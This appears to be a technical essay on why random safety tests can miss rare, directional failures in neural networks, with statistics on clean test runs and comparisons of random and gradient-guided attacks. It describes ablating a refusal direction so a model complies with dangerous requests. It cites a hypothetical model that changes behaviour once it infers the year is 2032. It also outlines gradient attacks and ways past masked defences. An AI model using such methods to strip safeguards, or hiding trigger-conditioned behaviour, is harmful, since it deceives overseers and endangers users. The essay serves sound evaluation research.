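# When random sampling misses the few directions that matter in safety testing

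## What random safety tests do and what they can miss

In a random safety test, the tester draws cases at random from a stated distribution, counts how many make a machine-learning model show the behaviour under test, and takes a low count as reassurance. For example, engineers add noise to images, security teams run batches of prompts, and interpretability researchers, who study the inside of a network, delete or disturb parts of it at random. These tests need few resources and no theory of how the model fails. But a low count describes only typical cases, and a model that behaves well in nearly all of them can still fail after one small, specific change.

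In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran a directed test and a random test on ResNet50, a standard network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They used 20,480 photographs from the ImageNet collection. For each photograph that the network classified correctly, they computed the direction of change in pixel values that would raise the network's error fastest, then looked for the smallest change in that direction that altered the predicted class. They found one for 94.2% of the photographs. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each of these vulnerable photographs, some up to ten times as large as the directed change. For 97.5% of these photographs, none of the random changes altered the class. A tester who ran only the random test would have concluded that even large random changes almost never affect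 the network's predictions, and would have missed its vulnerability to directed changes.

The *failure region* is the set of inputs, outputs or internal changes for which the model shows the behavior being tested. *Naive sampling*, also called Monte Carlo, means drawing independent cases from the stated distribution and counting how many fall in the failure region. If only a few directions in a very large space lead into that region, nearly every draw falls outside it, the count stays at zero and the model passes. *Adversarial search* is any procedure that looks for the worst case within an allowed set instead of sampling from it. It may reach the failure region in a few steps.

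### Directions, gradients and the inside of a language model

A vector is a list of numbers. Each photograph above is a vector of 150,528 numbers, because ResNet50 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and a direction is a vector of length one. All the directions in a space make up its unit sphere. A *random direction* is drawn uniformly from that sphere, regardless of what the model represents there.

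Intuition from two or three dimensions misleads here. On a flat map, a random arrow has a fair chance of pointing roughly towards any given town. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to any target fixed in advance, so almost all of a random push goes into changes that have nothing to do with the target. (The next section works out the overlap.)

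The gradient measures how quickly the model's error would rise as each number in the input increases. One backward pass through the network computes all 150,528 of these slopes. A small step along the gradient raises the error as much as any step of that size can. *Gradient-guided search* is adversarial search that uses these slopes to decide what to change next. When the boundary between two classes is flat, as in the simplest mathematical model that Sutton and colleagues study, the gradient gives exactly the shortest way across.

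A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector, the *residual stream*, that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector holds 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 model and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

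Software then picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so one prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature divides the scores before they become probabilities. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the scores unchanged, and lower values favour the likeliest tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token, so a tester who records one greedy answer per prompt sees only one of the many answers the model could give.

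### What each kind of test draws

**Noise on an input.** For images, the tester adds a random vector to the pixel values and counts a failure when the class changes. The space has as many dimensions as the image has values, which is 3,072 for the thumbnails in CIFAR-10, a common test collection, and about fifty times that for ImageNet photographs. Text does not allow arbitrarily small changes, so the tester swaps symbols instead, and the failure might be a wrong or harmful answer. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give each token a set probability of being replaced by one drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. They also test typing errors, synonyms and shuffled word order. A passage of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 allows more than six million different single swaps, and the number grows rapidly with each further swap.

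Chan and colleagues compare the random swaps with a gradient-guided attack. At a chosen position, they use the gradient of the model's error with respect to the token's vector to shortlist the 50 replacements that should raise the error most. They then try each one in the model and keep the best, provided it does raise the error. The gradient is only a first guess because it describes the effect of small changes to the vector, and swapping a token makes a large one.

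**A component or direction to ablate.** *Ablation* removes something from a model's computation to see what depends on it. The tester may switch off an attention head, one of the units through which a transformer moves information between tokens. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 of them, few enough to try one by one, but they form about 10⁴³ possible subsets. Or the tester may remove a direction from the residual stream. If $h$ is the residual-stream vector and $d$ a direction, the ablated vector is

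$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d,$$

which is $h$ with its component along $d$ set to zero. The sampled space is then the unit sphere of the residual stream, with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In a safety test, a failure could be the loss of a safeguard: the model used to decline a dangerous request and now complies. (A later section covers experiments on the *refusal direction*, whose removal has this effect.)

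Most random ablations, however, serve as controls. A researcher who believes that one direction matters also removes a random direction, to show that not just any damage would have the same effect. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes a similar control for activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. The most extreme version of the control inserts a random vector of the same length as the original, so that only the direction differs. The researcher hopes that the random intervention will have little effect, and a small effect is not, on its own, evidence that the model is hard to break.

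**A prompt or an answer.** Two distributions are in play here, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, separate them. One is the distribution of prompts that reach the model; the other is the distribution of answers that the model gives to any one prompt. For the second they define *query risk*, the probability that the answer to a given prompt $c$ is harmful:

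$$Q(c) = \Pr_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\left[\,h(x; c) = 1\,\right].$$

Here $p(\cdot \mid c)$ is the model's distribution of answers to $c$, and $h$ is a judge, usually another model, that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. A failure is any answer the judge marks as harmful, so an error by the judge becomes an error in the risk.

Neither distribution is over a space with an obvious dimension, but both spaces are vast. An answer of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible forms. Text also has no geometric directions, so the equivalent of "a few directions" is a small set of wordings or a rare turn in the answer. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a model that behaves as its developers want until it infers from its input that the year is 2032, then does something completely different. Prompts drawn from today's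 text would not trigger this change. Changing the dates on old news articles might not either, because a capable model could notice that the other details do not fit.

A **steering vector** is a fixed vector that the tester adds to the residual stream while the model runs, to change its behaviour. In a random steering test, the tester draws the vector's direction at random from the unit sphere in the residual stream, usually at one layer, so the space again has thousands of dimensions. A failure is a change for the worse in what the model writes, such as complying with a request it would otherwise refuse.

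The size of the push matters as much as its direction. A very small vector does nothing, and a very large one turns the output into nonsense whichever way it points. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, deal with part of this by rotating the existing activation $a$ towards the chosen direction while keeping its length fixed:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\lVert a \rVert\,\hat{d}_{\perp}.$$

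The angle $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $\hat{d}_{\perp}$ is the part of the direction that is perpendicular to $a$, rescaled to length one. Two directions tested at the same angle therefore differ only in where they point.

The natural comparison is with *candidate feature directions*, which researchers think represent concepts the model uses. One way to find them is to average the model's activations over sentences about a man, do the same for matching sentences about a woman, and subtract one average from the other. Another is to search for the direction that most affects later layers. A third is to use a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions.

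### Existence, size and rate

"Is this model robust?" can mean three things. Here $A$ is the set of changes the tester allows, $F$ is the failure region, and $D$ is the distribution the test draws from.

- **Existence:** does any allowed change cause a failure, so that $A$ and $F$ overlap?
- **Size:** how small is the smallest change in $F$?
- **Rate:** how probable is it that a draw from $D$ lands in $F$?

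Several fields make a similar division under other names. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts adversarial robustness, which depends on whether a worst-case example exists within a set distance, with probabilistic robustness, the probability that the prediction stays correct under random changes. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), which covers systems such as aircraft and self-driving cars, sets three tasks similar to those listed above: find any failure, find the most likely failure, and estimate the probability of failure. The second task looks for the most probable change that causes a failure instead of the smallest. The two are the same for ordinary bell-curve noise that is equally strong in every direction, because smaller disturbances are then always more probable than larger ones.

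Naive sampling measures the failure rate directly. The share of draws that fail is an unbiased estimate of the rate, and for a given rate its accuracy depends on the number of draws, not on the dimension of the space. If one case in twenty fails, a few hundred draws will show it, whether the space has three dimensions or a hundred thousand. If only one case in a million fails, the same few hundred draws will almost certainly contain no failures. The tester must then either draw far more samples or use a method such as importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where failures are common and then corrects the estimate for the change in distribution.

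A failure rate also applies only to the distribution the test inputs were drawn from. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) points out that the standard methods assume a noise distribution fixed in advance, while in practice the tester rarely knows the true one. Hilton cares about very rare failures because a shift in the inputs can make them much more common. Even without a shift, rare failures happen regularly when a model is used heavily. In an example from Angell and colleagues, a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produces one such answer a day on average.

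A single failure in a random test proves that failures exist, but a run without failures doesn't rule them out, because the failure region may be too small to hit. Random sampling is worse at finding the smallest change that can cause a failure. As the ResNet50 experiment shows, the smallest failing change it finds may be more than ten times as large as the smallest one that exists.

By contrast, a successful adversarial attack proves that a failure exists and puts an upper limit on the size of the smallest perturbation that causes one, but it gives little information about how often failures occur. A failed attack is only weak evidence that no failure exists, because a better attack might have succeeded. The two results of the ResNet50 experiment are therefore consistent. The network is unlikely to fail under noise of that kind, even though someone who can compute a gradient can make it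 fail on almost any photograph.

Which of the three a tester needs depends on where the inputs come from. For a camera subject to random sensor noise, the rate may be enough. Existence and size matter more when someone is deliberately searching for weaknesses, such as a person trying to extract dangerous instructions. A public chatbot receives inputs from both ordinary users and people looking for weaknesses, and a rate measured on ordinary users will understate what a determined user can find.

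### Concentration is a hypothesis

The idea that a particular model's failures lie in a few directions is still a hypothesis, and the tester has to check it for each model and each kind of test. Sutton and colleagues give a mathematical case in which it is false. In their main model, a gap separates the centres of the two classes, and the chance that a random change causes an error falls towards zero as dimensions are added. In a second model, the classes fill two half-balls that touch along their flat faces. Typical points then sit very close to the boundary, and the chance of an error under random noise stays above a fixed positive value however many dimensions there are, so random noise finds these failures easily. Similarly, a language model with weak safeguards could give harmful answers to so many prompts that testers wouldn't need to search for them.

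The case that a network's sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions rests partly on theory. Many researchers think that language models store more features than they have dimensions by packing them into nearly perpendicular directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim test a prediction of that theory, that a model computing with such features should respond more strongly to a push along a feature than to a push in a generic direction. The sensitive directions may be few only relative to the size of the space. A model could have tens of thousands of them, and they would still cover only a tiny fraction of a sphere in 4,096 dimensions.

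Testers can check whether random sampling is missing failures by running a random test and a directed search on the same model, with the same limit on the size of the change and the same definition of failure. For every token swap that the attack makes, Chan and colleagues make a random swap at the same position, so the two sets of edits differ only in how the new token is chosen. If the directed search finds failures and the random draws do not, that is good evidence that the failure region is small and hard to hit by chance. If the random draws fail about as often as the directed ones, the region is broad and random sampling works well. If neither finds failures, the question stays open, since the search may have been too weak.

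## Working out what a clean random test rules out

If a random test finds no failures, the number of draws is enough to work out which failure rates are unlikely and which remain plausible. When the draws are directions in a high-dimensional space, the dimension also matters, because it limits how closely any draw is likely to align with the failure region. Testers should do both of these short calculations before running the test, since they may show that it has almost no chance of finding the failure.

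### The chance of seeing no failures

Let $p$ be the probability that one draw lands in the failure region. One draw misses the region with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability

$$\Pr[\text{no failures}] = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-np},$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$.

Suppose a model fails on 1 input in 10,000. A test of 1,000 random inputs has a $0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905$ probability of finding no failures. Even a test of 10,000 inputs, which contains one failure on average, finds none 37% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 30,000 inputs, the solution to $0.9999^n = 0.05$. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the chance of a clean result for a range of test sizes. Of the sizes below, the smallest, 520, is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests,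 and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviews.

| True failure rate | 520 draws | 2,100 draws | 10,000 draws | 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

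In practice the tester knows $n$ and wants to learn about $p$, so the formula has to run backwards. The upper limit $p_u$ is the rate at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p_u)^n = 0.05, \qquad p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a test finds zero failures in $n$ draws, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. This is the *rule of three*, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The rule is an old one in medicine. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it the same way for small trials, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons reporting no complications in more than 30 patients.

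A thousand clean draws therefore put the rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, and a clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts puts it below 0.57%, or 1 in 174. "With 95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. That probability would also depend on what the tester believed beforehand. A stricter standard requires more draws. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided 99% interval for the rate of harmful answers to a single prompt, and with no failures in $n$ draws its upper end is about $5.3/n$.

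Making the limit ten times lower takes ten times as many draws. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker for which one crash would outweigh the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. By the rule of three, showing that the car crashes less than once per 100 million miles would take about 300 million test miles without a crash. The problem also arises in the paper's simulations, where a humanoid trained to stand without falling still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, testers would need more episodes than its whole training run.

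If the true failure rate is far below $1/n$, the number of failures in $n$ random samples gives almost no information about how rare the failure is. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the sample will nearly always contain no failures, whether the true rate is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

### Multiplying by use

Whether a limit of 0.3% is low enough depends on how often people will use the model. If the failure rate in use is $p$, then $N$ uses produce $Np$ failures on average. After a clean test of $n$ draws, that average could still be as high as about $3N/n$.

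For a service with a million uses a day, a clean test of 1,000 draws is compatible with as many as 3,000 failures a day. The model that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass such a test nine times in ten, yet produce 100 failures a day. OpenAI has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each of them sent one message a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean 100,000 failures a day.

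The tester can also start from an acceptable number of failures. To show with 95% confidence that a service with a million daily uses has fewer than one failure a day on average, the test needs three million clean draws, or three days of traffic. That is feasible when a program can judge the answers cheaply, but not when each case needs an expert.

### What counts as one draw

The formula assumes independent draws, and prompt sets rarely supply them. Their writers often start from a few templates and vary the wording, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics. If each family has $m$ prompts and the results within a family have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ prompts carry about as much information as

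$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 153, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. This is a rule of thumb. For a formal interval, Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the dependence directly, such as the beta-binomial.

A test result also applies only to what was sampled and counted. Kaur's example is the published report on Anthropic's Claude 2, for which the testers sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and found a problem with four prompts. Those numbers put the share of problem prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%. Users receive answers, but the share of harmful answers can't be calculated from a count of problem prompts. Likewise, a thousand clean answers to one prompt limit the query risk of that prompt only.

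The limit is also weaker if the judge misses failures. If the judge catches only a fraction $s$ of harmful answers, a clean run bounds the rate of *detected* failures by $3/n$ and the true rate by $3/(sn)$, so the limit doubles when the judge catches half of them.

### A limit for one distribution only

These limits apply only to the distribution that the tester sampled, and Nazeri and colleagues show that changing the temperature is enough to leave it. They sampled one model's answers to one prompt at two temperatures, and saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. A tester who had stopped at 0.7 would have had a correct limit for that temperature but none for 1.0.

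Inputs can shift in the same way. Suppose the tester draws inputs from a distribution $D$ and users' inputs follow another, $U$. The failure region may take up a tiny share of $D$ and most of $U$, so a clean test on $D$ doesn't limit the failure rate on $U$ without an assumption that connects the two. One option is to assume that no input is more than $M$ times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most $M$ times the rate in the test, and the limit becomes $3M/n$. With 1,000 clean draws and $M = 20$, the limit is 6%. No finite $M$ exists if users send any kind of input that the test could never have drawn.

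Test prompts can differ greatly from the messages people actually send. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, prompts from the test sets scored about 0.19 against each other and 0.055 against the real messages. The messages came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test sets resemble real attacks.

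### How little a random direction overlaps with a fixed one

Suppose now that the tester pushes the model's activations in random directions, and that the model fails only when a push goes far enough along one particular direction $v$. Whether a push of a given size causes a failure depends on the overlap between its direction $u$ and $v$. Since both have length one, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

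The typical overlap follows from symmetry. Rotating the space does not change the distribution of $u$, so we can rotate it until $v$ lies along the first axis. The cosine is then just the first entry, $u_1$. The squared entries of $u$ add up to one,

$$u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_d^2 = 1,$$

and no axis differs from any other, so each squared entry averages $1/d$. The directions $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely, so $u_1$ itself averages zero. Its standard deviation is therefore

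$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[u_1^2]} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, lists the widths of many language models. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, which makes the standard deviation 0.036. Mistral 7B and the smallest LLaMA have 4,096, which makes it exactly 1/64, or about 0.016. In a space of that size, 95% of random directions lie within two degrees of perpendicular to $v$. (The same square root of $d$ governs random noise on images, which the next section covers.)

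Drawing more directions helps very little. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact distribution of the angle $\theta$ between two random directions. Its density is proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{d-2}$, which is very close to a bell curve around 90 degrees when $d$ is large. For 4,096 dimensions, the best of a million draws has a cosine of only about 0.08, and the best of a billion usually falls short of 0.1. Reaching 0.16 would take more than $10^{24}$ draws. The chance that a single draw reaches 0.5 is below 1 in $10^{250}$. (That last figure needs the exact density. So far from the centre, the bell curve is wrong by more than thirty powers of ten.)

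A model may of course have more than one dangerous direction. If there are $k$ of them, all perpendicular to one another, the part of $u$ that lies in the space they span has an average squared length of $k/d$. The root-mean-square overlap is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}},$$

which for 100 directions in 4,096 dimensions is 10/64, or about 0.16. This figure applies if any mixture of the 100 directions is dangerous. If the model fails only when a push follows one of them closely, what counts is the largest of the 100 separate overlaps, which is typically about 0.04.

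These results hold only if the tester draws evenly from the whole sphere, and vectors taken from a real model are not spread evenly. Luisto finds that the vectors for two different tokens in the smallest GPT-2 have an average cosine of 0.27, more than seven times the standard deviation for random directions. A tester who builds pushes from real activations can't rely on the $1/\sqrt{d}$ formula and should measure the overlaps instead.

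### Why more draws do not fix weak overlap

Rarity and weak overlap both produce clean results, but they need different remedies. To see the difference, suppose a network with 4,096 dimensions fails whenever a push moves its activations at least one unit along $v$. A push of length 1 along $v$ causes a failure. A random push of length $s$ moves the activations along $v$ by $s$ times its cosine with $v$, so it causes a failure only if that cosine is at least $1/s$.

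| Length of random push | Cosine needed | Chance of failure per draw | Draws for a 95% chance of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | below 1 in 10²⁵⁰ | more than 10²⁵⁰ |
| 10 | 0.1 | about 1 in 14 billion | over 40 billion |
| 20 | 0.05 | about 1 in 1,500 | about 4,400 |
| 64 | 0.016 | about 1 in 6 | 18 |

At length 20, failures are rare enough that a test of 500 draws would probably find none, but a test of 5,000 would probably find at least one. At length 2, the no-failure formula still holds, but the failure rate is so low that no practical number of draws would turn up a failure, even though a directed push half as long causes one every time. The rule of three correctly shows that random pushes of length 2 almost never cause failures, but this doesn't help judge whether someone could break the model on purpose.

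One remedy is to lengthen the push, and the table makes this look easy. But a random push of length 20 that just reaches the threshold moves the activations one unit along $v$ and almost 20 units in directions unrelated to $v$. That extra movement may garble the output or damage some other ability, and the tester can't easily tell whether a failure came from $v$ or from the general damage.

If the tester can narrow the search to 100 dimensions that include $v$, the standard deviation of the overlap rises from 1/64 to 1/10, and the chance of a cosine of at least 0.5 rises from below 1 in $10^{250}$ to about 1 in 20 million. Gradients and candidate feature directions can narrow the search much further. These methods require some knowledge of the model's internals, and the narrower search misses any failure outside the chosen dimensions.

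The calculation also provides a check on its assumption that only one direction is dangerous. Under that assumption, random pushes of length 10 should make this network fail once in 14 billion draws. If they made it fail once in a hundred, the assumption would be wrong, and either many directions would be dangerous or the network would be fragile to pushes in general. Random pushes weaken refusal in some chat models at similar rates, as a later section describes.

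### When random draws are enough

Random draws work well when the failure region is large. If a model fails on 1% of the cases in the test distribution, 299 draws give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and seven of Kaur's eight test sets have at least that many cases. A clean result on one of those sets is real evidence against a failure rate that high. Kaur measures the strength of such evidence by comparing a model with one that fails half as often. On 520 prompts, a clean run is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails 0.5% of the time as from one that fails 1% of the time. If the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so it tells the tester almost nothing about which model is being tested.

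Random pushes also work when a large share of directions is dangerous. With 1,024 dangerous directions out of 4,096, the root-mean-square overlap is 0.5, so a typical random push needs to be only about twice as long as a directed one.

Random tests are the right tool for questions about average behaviour. Suppose a chatbot wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests. A tester who randomly samples a thousand harmless requests from real traffic can estimate that rate with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

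## Testing a model against noise in its inputs

Random and directed changes are easiest to compare on images, where both are vectors added to the pixel values and their lengths can be measured. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that, for a linear classifier with $d$-dimensional inputs, random noise must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the smallest directed change that alters the answer before the noise alters it too.

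### Where the square root comes from

A linear classifier with two classes computes $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and chooses the class by the sign of $f$. Its decision boundary, the set of points where $f$ is zero, is flat, and the shortest way there runs along $w$. The smallest change that alters the class therefore has length

$$r^* = \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

A step of length $t$ in a random direction $u$ changes $f$ by $t\,\lVert w \rVert \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $u$ and $w$. Stepping forwards or backwards along $u$, the tester reaches the boundary when

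$$|t| = \frac{r^*}{|\cos\theta|}.$$

The cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, as the previous section showed, so $|t|$ is typically about $\sqrt{d}\,r^*$. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 pixel values, that is about $388\,r^*$.

The theorem bounds the greatest noise length at which at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the random changes succeed. For $\varepsilon$ of 1%, this length is between $0.31\sqrt{d}$ and $1.07\sqrt{d}$ times $r^*$. In high dimensions it is close to $\sqrt{d}/2.33$ times $r^*$, because a normally distributed value is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time.

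Fawzi and colleagues measured the gap on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 4s from 5s, using 784-pixel images scaled to length 1. The smallest directed change averaged 0.08 and the random noise 0.97, a ratio of about 12, which matches $\sqrt{784}/2.33$. The noise was nearly as long as the image itself and longer than the average distance from an image to the nearest one of the other digit, which was 0.72. Two classifiers with curved boundaries had ratios of 11 and 10.

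### A search inside a random subspace

A tester can also mix the two approaches. In *semi-random noise*, the tester picks a subspace of $m$ dimensions at random and then searches for the smallest change within it. The best direction available to a linear classifier's tester is the part of $w$ that lies in the subspace. That part has a length of about $\sqrt{m/d}\,\lVert w \rVert$, so the smallest change in the subspace is about

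$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;r^*.$$

With $m = 1$ this is random noise, and with $m = d$ it is a full search. Even a small subspace closes most of the gap for an ImageNet photograph:

| Dimensions searched | Share of all dimensions | Length needed, as a multiple of $r^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% | about 388 |
| 10 | 0.007% | about 123 |
| 100 | 0.07% | about 39 |
| 1,505 | 1% | about 10 |
| 37,632 | 25% | about 2 |
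| 150,528 | 100% | 1 |

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, tested the formula on four combinations of deep network and image collection. For each combination, they used 1,000 images and subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the full number of dimensions. The average length needed was never more than 10% above the prediction.

A formula for flat boundaries works on these networks because their boundaries curve very little near typical images. But the fewer dimensions the tester searches, the farther the noise must move an image to reach the boundary, and the flatter the boundary must be for the theorem to hold. The measurements go no lower than one hundredth of the dimensions, so they support the full $\sqrt{d}$ factor less directly. In the ResNet50 experiment, random changes altered the class of 2.5% of the vulnerable photographs, which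 would be practically impossible if the boundary were flat. Either the boundary curves towards those photographs, or there is a much closer error in a direction that the single gradient step missed.

A search over only a few dimensions can still find a change that fools a model. In one demonstration in the 2016 paper, the search could only add combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" to a picture, at various positions and sizes. It found a combination too faint to see that changed the network's answer to "pineapple".

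### Following the gradient

The usual search for a small change to an image is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. For a limit on how far any one pixel value may move, it works like this:

1. Start from the image, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the slope of the model's error with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the error.
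4. Trim any change that exceeds the limit, and any pixel value outside the valid range.
5. If the class has not changed, return to step 2, until the allotted number of steps runs out.
6. If the class has changed, repeat the search with a smaller limit. If not, try a larger one.

The tester estimates the smallest failing change as the smallest limit at which the search succeeds. Step 3 moves all pixel values by the same amount because using the full allowance on every pixel raises the error most when the slopes are constant. The 2015 paper used a related method that adds a penalty for the length of the change and varies the penalty's weight. Fawzi and colleagues note in that paper that such a search gives only an upper bound on the smallest change. The error may have several peaks, and the search can end at one that isn't the highest.

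A search for inputs that cause errors can mislead as badly as a random test when it finds none, and one reason it may find none is that it ran for too few steps. In the experiments of *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, an undefended network still classified 3.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after three steps of search and 0.05% after ten. It classified none correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of several strong attacks.

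The function an attack climbs can matter far more than the number of steps it takes. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues tested a network trained with CVaR, a method that learns from the worst-scoring share of random noise draws on each image. The network classified 41.8% of images correctly under ten steps of PGD and 33.5% under twenty. Under twenty steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which raises the gap between the scores of the wrong and right classes instead of the usual error, the figure fell to zero. Both attacks took twenty steps, so the difference came from the function they climbed. A tester who ran only PGD might have called the network moderately robust. A network trained on PGD's own adversarial examples dropped only from 49.5% to 49.2% in the same comparison.

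### Defences that only blocked the search

Many published defences have failed in this way. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) counted hundreds of papers on defences since 2014 but knew of only one method whose reported robustness a third party had confirmed. That method was adversarial training, in which the developer runs an attack on each training image and trains the network on the results.

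Several of the other defences cleaned up the image before it reached the network, by reducing the number of colour levels, applying JPEG compression, or resizing and padding the image at random. Rounding pixel values to a few levels produces a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. A search that follows the gradient then stalls, even though the failure region is still there. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that methods of this type had stopped the standard attacks without making the networks more robust. An attacker can get past the rounding by using a smooth substitute when computing the gradient, or by using a search that needs no gradient.

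Random noise helped expose these defences. Ford and colleagues tested several of them under Gaussian noise, which adds an independent draw from a bell curve to each pixel value, and found no improvement over an undefended network. A real increase in the distance to the nearest error should normally reduce errors in noise too, so a defence that helps against an attack but not at all against noise is suspect. The check has exceptions, such as an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits that did resist small directed changes but was no better in noise.

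Training against a weak attack fails in a similar way. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) report that a network trained on examples produced by a single gradient step classified 87.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 0.01% under a multi-step attack. Even full adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with provable robustness, points out that developers can measure the benefit of adversarial training only with the attacks they know.

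### The case that noise errors and adversarial errors are the same

Ford and colleagues argue that errors on noisy images and errors close to the clean image usually belong to the same failure region, which random and adversarial tests measure in different ways. They disagree with the view that adversarial errors are a strange phenomenon that random tests can't detect. On their account, if a network has a visible error rate in noise, we should expect it to have errors very near its inputs.

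Their argument begins with a flat boundary at distance $r$ from the clean image. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that part is a single bell-curve variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $t$, the error rate is

$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

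For $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The formula does not include the dimension $d$, but the length of the noise grows with it and is close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the noise is about 5.5 long, so an error rate of 1% implies that the nearest error is more than twenty times closer to the image than a typical draw is. The square-root theorem applies the same geometry in the opposite direction.

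For a failure region of any other shape, the formula doesn't limit how far the nearest error can be from the *clean* image. If a model failed on everything farther than $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from a photograph and on nothing nearer, about half of all noisy copies would cause errors, yet the nearest error would be as far from the photograph as a typical noisy copy.

A limit does hold for the *noisy* images, whatever the shape of the region. It comes from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a region has probability $\mu$ under the noise, then the set of points within distance $s$ of the region has probability at least

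$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{s}{\sigma}\right).$$

Setting $s = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ makes this one half, so at least half of the noisy images lie within that distance of an error. Among error regions with the same error rate, one with a flat boundary keeps these images as far from errors as possible. If 1% of draws at $\sigma = 0.1$ are errors, a typical noisy image is at most 0.23 from an error, even if the clean image is much farther from one.

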